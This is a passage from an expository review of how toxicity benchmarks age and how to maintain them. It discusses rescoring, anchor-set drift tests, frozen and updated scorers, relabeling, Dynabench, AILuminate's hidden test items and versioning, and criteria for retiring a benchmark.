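| Relabeling a sample by hand | Language drift, norm drift | Labels outside the sample | Raters' time and exposure to abuse |
| Dating labels and policies | Changes in written rules | Labels that are already wrong | Almost nothing |
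| Refreshing prompts | Language drift, new kinds of model, saturation | Scorer errors | A break with older results |
| Rotating hidden test items | Contamination | Scorer errors | Outsiders can't check the test |

### Rescoring and scoring dates

Researchers can rescore a benchmark by running every model's saved texts through the same version of a scorer, so that differences between models no longer reflect different scoring dates. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring any outputs that earlier papers released and assuming that scores for unreleased outputs are out of date. When they rescored HELM in 2023, 24 of its 37 models changed rank.

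Scoring a model's outputs usually takes less compute than generating them. HELM's 37 models produced about 185,000 continuations in total, which a small classifier could score with modest compute. Generating those texts again would require access to models that their developers may have withdrawn. A team should therefore publish its models' outputs along with the average scores.

Once the Perspective API closes, a team that wants to compare old and new models on one scale will have to score all the stored outputs again with a different tool. If the team sorts prompts by toxicity, it will have to rescore those too.

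Recording the date on which each model was scored takalmost no effort. With the date, readers can see that Perspective scores from 2021 and 2024 may not match, although they can't tell which version of Perspective produced them. Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to save Perspective scores for their datasets before the shutdown, along with the query date and the cutoff they used.

Version numbers, where they exist, are better than dates. Hartmann and colleagues point to EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for testing language models. Each of its tests has a version number, which contributors raise whenever a change would make results incomparable with earlier ones, and they log the date and the reason. A version number wouldn't be enough for a test that calls a hosted scorer, because the company running the scorer could replace it while the test's version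 number stayed the same.

### Checking for drift with an anchor set

Rescoring everything whenever a new model arrives is wasteful if the scorer hasn't changed. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmarks like HELM keep a control set, or anchor set, and rescore it each time they add a model. They don't say how large it should be or how to decide that it has shifted, but a workable procedure would be:

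1. Choose 1,000 texts, many of them near the cutoff. Include outputs from several models, as well as dialect, foreign names and disguised swear words, since past updates affected some kinds of text much more than others.
2. Score the texts and save every score with the date.
3. Score the same texts again before adding a new model.
4. Count how many texts crossed the cutoff in each direction.
5. Test whether the two counts differ by more than chance.
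6. If they do, rescore the stored outputs of every model.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 texts were toxic at first, and that the second scoring gives these results:

| | Toxic now | Non-toxic now |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic before | 340 | 60 |
| Non-toxic before | 10 | 590 |

The share of toxic texts has fallen from 40% to 35%. McNemar's test, which is for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the texts whose label changed. If the scorer had no tendency to become more lenient or stricter, about half of those 70 texts should have moved each way. With *b* texts moving one way and *c* the other, the statistic is

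(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 10)² / (60 + 10) = 2500/70 ≈ 35.7.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A value of 35.7 would arise by chance less than once in 100 million times, so the scorer has become more lenient on texts like these.

The team must now rescore the outputs of every model in its table, including those whose results it published only a month ago. If the benchmark sorts prompts by toxicity, the prompts need new scores too. If the team can't rescore a model, Pozzobon and colleagues advise marking its result as outdated or removing it.

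This test would easily have detected the drift between 2020 and 2023. In a random sample of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, about 104 would have changed from toxic to non-toxic and about 2 the other way, giving a statistic near 100.

McNemar's test can miss a change that has no overall direction. If 35 texts had crossed the cutoff in each direction, the statistic would be zero, even though 7% of the labels would have changed and the models' ranking could have changed too. An ordinary classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so a team using one should treat any changed score as a sign of a new version and rescore. It should also compare average scores, because the test misses changes that don't cross the cutoff, such as a drop from 0.9 to 0.6.

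Language models used as judges are harder to monitor because they can change their verdicts without an update. In Ayyagari's tests, up to 9.7% of verdicts changed this way, equivalent to 97 texts out of 1,000. Seventy changed labels would therefore be normal, though a split of 60 to 10 would still be unusual. Scoring the anchor set twice on the same day shows how much of the change is noise.

### Why a formula can't replace rescoring

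A formula that converts old Perspective API scores into new ones can't replace rescoring. It would work if the scores had shifted uniformly, but after the API changed, texts with the same old score could get different new ones.

Two prompts with vulgar words both scored 0.10 in 2020, but in 2023 one scored 0.78 and the other 0.57. No formula based only on the 2020 score could produce both new scores. Over the same period, the harmless opening about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, moving from far above those two prompts to far below them. A formula that preserved the order of the old scores would therefore rank these texts incorrectly.

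The same is true of averages for whole models. Suppose two models both averaged 0.40 under the old scorer and now average 0.25 and 0.35. Someone who has only the old averages can't tell that the models differ, let alone which is better. This problem is realistic, since the updates before 2023 made UDDIA look worse and DAPT look better relative to competing methods.

A conversion formula can still be useful for a narrower purpose, such as tracking the average toxicity of one forum. A researcher could score a large sample of the forum's comments with both versions and estimate how much the average differs between them. The estimate would be reasonable for that forum as long as people there kept writing in much the same way.

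### Running a frozen and an updated scorer side by side

Results stay comparable over time only if the scorer doesn't change, but a scorer must be updated to stay accurate as language changes, so any choice of scorer involves a trade-off between comparability and accuracy.

A team can get some of both by using two scorers, provided that it has kept the old outputs. Suppose it tests one model in 2026 and another in 2030 and finds these shares of toxic outputs:

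| | Scorer frozen in 2026 | Scorer updated in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 model | 4% | 5% |
| 2030 model | 2% | 5% |

With only the frozen scorer, the team would report that toxicity had halved, but the updated scorer shows no improvement. The newer model's outputs may contain insults that the frozen scorer doesn't detect, or the updated scorer may be wrongly flagging the newer model's style as toxic. People can find out which by reading the outputs on which the two scorers disagree, probably a few hundred out of 10,000.

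If both scorers rank the models in the same order, the team can be more confident that the ranking doesn't depend on the scorer version. It can't be certain, because the scorers may share a weakness, such as missing calmly worded hate speech, especially if one is a retrained version of the other.

Using both a frozen scorer and an updated one seems the best arrangement for a benchmark meant to last, and it doesn't take many resources. The frozen scorer only has to score new outputs. The updated one has to rescore everything after each update, but the team needs to keep only the original and latest versions running. The team should stop using the frozen scorer for headline results when manual checks show that it catches clearly fewer toxic texts than the updated one.

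Hartmann and colleagues similarly suggest using their archive of Perspective scores only as a fixed reference for historical comparisons. They recommend basing new evaluations on human labels where possible, or on calibrated open-weight classifiers. They ask researchers who use language-model judges to disclose the settings and the system prompt. They also conclude that no available classifier has both a properly fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures, so a frozen scorer can give perfectly repeatable results and still measure the wrong thing.

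### Relabeling by hand

Only people can judge whether a label still matches what people find offensive, but a team can estimate how many labels are out of date by having raters relabel a random sample. Suppose a team draws 400 comments at random from a set of 10,000, has five raters judge each one, and finds that 32 of the new labels (8%) differ from the stored ones. The margin of error is about 2.7 points, so between roughly 500 and 1,100 labels would change if the full set were relabeled.

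Some of those labels would have changed even if standards had stayed the same, because raters are inconsistent and panels differ. The team could estimate how many by having a second new panel label the same 400 comments a few weeks later. If the two new panels also disagree on 8% of labels, the test provides no evidence that the benchmark has aged.

A sample also doesn't identify the outdated labels among the other 9,600 comments. The team could search for those by relabeling comments that contain reclaimed slurs or that an old and a new scorer rate differently. It would find more errors per hour this way, but it couldn't use the error rate in these hand-picked comments to estimate the rate for the whole dataset.

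Five judgments on each of 400 comments make 2,000 judgments, which most projects can afford. The risk to raters is less visible. Pozzobon and colleagues cite research warning that people who read highly toxic material for a living can suffer lasting psychological harm, which is a good reason to relabel no more than necessary.

Labels that follow a written policy should include the policy's date. A label such as "hateful under Meta's rules of February 2024" stays true after Meta changes its rules, though it doesn't show whether the post is acceptable now.

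### New test items from Dynabench

A team can keep collecting new items instead of repairing old ones. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) presented a platform for this. People write examples that try to fool a current model, and researchers add the successful ones to the dataset and use it to train a new model, which people then try to fool. The process can bring in new insults and new ways of disguising them as they appear. It also makes the benchmark harder to saturate, because each round targets the latest model's weaknesses.

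Dynabench also continued after its sponsor, Meta, lost interest in it. It moved to MLCommons in 2022. Hartmann and colleagues contrast this with the Perspective API, which Jigsaw is closing without handing it to anyone.

There is some evidence that these examples have drifted away from ordinary abuse. On the dated Reddit comments that Di Bonaventura and colleagues used, the classifier trained on only the first round of Dynabench data had an average macro F1 of 0.598. The models from the three later rounds were trained on more examples but scored lower, at 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592. The first-round model also did best on the sentences with newly coined words, where its label changed in 3.5% of pairs, compared with 5.0% to 6.5% for the later models.

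Di Bonaventura and colleagues warn that such training may produce an unrealistic mix of examples. This is plausible, because a sentence written to trick a classifier may look nothing like what people post on Reddit. However, the first-round model's advantage comes from the older posts. On the posts from 2022, the four models are practically tied, with macro F1 scores, recalculated from the published figures, of 0.580, 0.578, 0.573 and 0.582. Most of the posts were also translated from Indonesian.

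The result is a reason to test on ordinary posts as well as Dynabench's examples, because a model that does well on trick sentences may be no better at moderating a forum. But the result is about training data, so it doesn't show that Dynabench's examples make a bad test.

Adding new items also means that new results can't be compared directly with old ones. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that a benchmark that keeps changing takes a lot of work and gives researchers no steady baseline. If a model's toxicity rate rises from 2% to 4% after a refresh, the new prompts may simply be harder. A team can measure the change in difficulty by keeping some old prompts in the new version and running at least one old model on both versions. However, the team can't rerun hosted models that their developers have already withdrawn.

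### Hidden prompts and versions in AILuminate

AILuminate is the most developed attempt to maintain a safety benchmark over time. It covers 12 hazards, only one of which is hate, so it isn't strictly a toxicity test. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 24,000 prompts. MLCommons split them at random into 12,000 practice prompts, which developers can request, and 12,000 official prompts, which it keeps secret. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Only 1,200 of the practice prompts are public.

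The practice and official prompts come from the same pool, so a model should do about equally well on both. If it breaks the rules on 1% of the practice prompts (120 answers) but 2% of the official ones (240 answers), its developer has probably tuned it to the practice set. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve to replace official ones.

The scorer combines several language models, and MLCommons also keeps secret which ones it uses and how it combines their outputs. If it disclosed this, a developer could build the same scorer into its product, block every answer the scorer would flag, and get a perfect grade while still giving harmful answers that the scorer misses.

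MLCommons requires developers who advertise an AILuminate result to give the version number and to label results from withdrawn versions as "obsolete". They may publish new results from an old version only in scientific work that also reports results from the latest version. These rules prevent people from accidentally comparing grades across versions, but they also mean AILuminate isn't designed to show whether models have become safer over several years.

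Small differences can still decide a grade. A model is "Very Good" on a hazard if it breaks the rules at most half as often as the reference system. If the reference system breaks them on 10 of the 1,000 hate prompts, a model that does so on 5 is "Very Good" and one that does so on 6 is only "Good". Ghosh and colleagues report that scorer error is the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and acknowledge that a model's margin of error can span more than one grade.

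MLCommons (2026) is now building a system to decide which prompts to replace. It plans to use item response theory, a method from school and medical exams that estimates how informative each question is. In a common form of the method, the chance that a model answers a prompt safely is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*))),

where *θ* is how safe the model is overall, *d* is how difficult the prompt is, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Take two models with *θ* = 0 and *θ* = 1, and a prompt with *d* = 0. If *a* is 2, they answer safely 50% and 88% of the time. If *a* is 0.2, the figures are 50% and 55%, so the prompt is nearly useless for telling them apart and MLCommons could replace it.

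This will be hard for rare failures. If models fail a typical prompt 1% of the time, testing 30 models once each produces an average of 0.3 failures per prompt, too few to estimate anything about that prompt. MLCommons would have to run each prompt many times or estimate values for groups of similar prompts. It would also have to keep some prompts that current models pass, because they cover serious harms that a future model might get wrong. The plan partly addresses this by checking that all 12 hazards stay covered after each change.

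MLCommons also intends to record who wrote each prompt and why, to send ambiguous cases to human reviewers, and to report the share of the test that people have checked. It cites a 2026 study in which disagreement between judges over individual items accounted for 44% to 61% of the variation in safety results. None of this has a track record yet, since the first parts of the system are due in 2026.

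### Whether secrecy works

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, scored 26 benchmarks on how well their developers guard against 57 possible failures. On longevity, one of the five scores, AILuminate got 75 out of 100, ToxiGen 10, the toxicity part of DecodingTrust 5, and RealToxicityPrompts 0.

These scores reflect expert judgment about precautions, not how long the benchmarks lasted. For example, the researchers gave a severity of 0.8 to the risk that developers run a test as many times as they like. AILuminate restricts such runs, which the researchers estimated cuts the likelihood by 70%, so it received 0.56 points (0.8 × 0.7). Some of the researchers had also worked on AILuminate. The researchers compared longevity scores with how fast models improved on seven benchmarks, but they say seven is far too few to draw a conclusion.

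Keeping test prompts private should help against contamination, since a developer can't train on prompts it has never seen. But models can still get better at the task until they all pass, which may be one reason Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from private test sets in the few benchmarks they studied that had them.

Prompts are also harder to keep secret once testing begins. If a company offers its model only through its own servers, it receives every hidden prompt when MLCommons runs the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that runs tests in cryptographically secured environments to keep the prompts hidden from the model's developer.

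Private testing also depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models are tested. MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for its French results but don't appear in them because the companies prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave the models out. With a public benchmark, anyone with access to a model could have run the test and published the result.

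Al-Lawati and colleagues object that private tests make independent checks harder, and they propose a way to publish test items that models can answer but not learn from. A language model converts the words of a prompt into internal numbers and can answer from those numbers alone, but training requires the words. A benchmark's developers could therefore publish the numbers and keep the words secret.

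For now this is only a proposal. The numbers are specific to one model, so testers would have to translate them for every other model, and a small translation error might change whether an assistant refuses. Outsiders also can't feed the numbers into a model they can reach only through a company's service. And the method wouldn't help RealToxicityPrompts, because its sentences have been on the web for years.

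### Ten requirements for a successor to Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements from Perspective's failures, five technical (T) and five about governance (G).

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| T1 Reproducibility | Record the model, dataset and metric behind each result, and keep a version that others can cite |
| T2 Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
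| T3 Context | Consider who is speaking, to whom and in reply to what, or report that this is unknown |
| T4 Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
| T5 Languages | Test each language and report its results separately |
| G1 Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from vendors and from the systems it evaluates |
| G2 Transparency | Open the model, training data and labeling rules to outside audits |
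| G3 Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| G4 Accountability | Have outsiders audit the tool continuously, and publish the findings and the fixes |
| G5 Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the project by leaving |

Privacy is one obstacle. To recognize a friendly use of a reclaimed slur, a scorer may need to know that the speaker belongs to the group the slur targets. Storing this information about millions of people would be dangerous, especially for members of persecuted groups. Publishing details about annotators carries a similar risk. Hartmann and colleagues could leave the texts out of their archive, but a tool that relies on context needs them.

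A scorer also needs long-term funding. It needs new data and new tests for as long as people use it, but research grants usually run out after a few years. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate the cost. They call on three academic associations (ACL, ACM and ICA) to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. The group could also take over tools that companies abandon.

The requirements are sensible, but even MLCommons, the best existing example of how to run such a project, doesn't meet them all. Hartmann and colleagues recommend it for its independence, accountability and stable funding, but its AILuminate benchmark keeps its scorer secret to prevent cheating, which conflicts with the demand for transparency. AILuminate also isn't fully independent of what it evaluates, because employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA helped to develop it and its sponsors could choose to have their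 own models included in the first results. A toxicity scorer for studying online comments can probably be open, because few people would train a system to beat it, but one that grades commercial models may need some secrecy, with outside auditors who can inspect it in confidence.

### When to retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that developers decide when to revise or retire a benchmark while they are still designing it. That is good advice, because people who have built a test, or whose model leads its table, will always find reasons to keep it. A team should stop using a toxicity benchmark to rank models if any of the following is true:

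- The gaps between the leading models are within the margin of error in two successive rounds of testing, and adding prompts doesn't separate them.
- Checks by hand find more errors than the gaps between models can bear. If 5% of labels are out of date, a lead of two points means little.
- The scorer has changed or disappeared, and nobody has the stored outputs needed to put old and new models on one scale.
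- Test items have leaked into training data, and there are no unseen ones to replace them.
- The benchmark follows a policy that no longer applies, or tests half-sentences when the models in question are chat assistants.

A benchmark that can no longer rank models may still work as a regression check, a routine test of whether a new version of a model is worse than earlier ones. This works only if a toxic answer to any of its prompts is still clearly a failure and the scorer stays fixed. Suppose earlier versions of a model gave about 3 toxic answers to 1,000 prompts. An equally safe new version would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of giving 9 or more, so 9 is a reasonable threshold for investigating. A result of 2 or 4 wouldn't indicate that the model had become better or worse.

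Benchmarks with wrong labels shouldn't be kept even for this purpose. If a dataset still marks reclaimed slurs as abuse, a classifier that stops flagging them will fail the check, and its developers may undo the improvement.

When a team retires a benchmark, it should publish the date, the reason and the last version, and keep the prompts and outputs available so others can rescore them. Once the Perspective API shuts down, researchers can no longer add to the RealToxicityPrompts results scored with it. They can still use the prompts with a downloaded scorer, mainly for base models and regression checks, but they should name the scorer and its version in every result and report the new results in a separate table.
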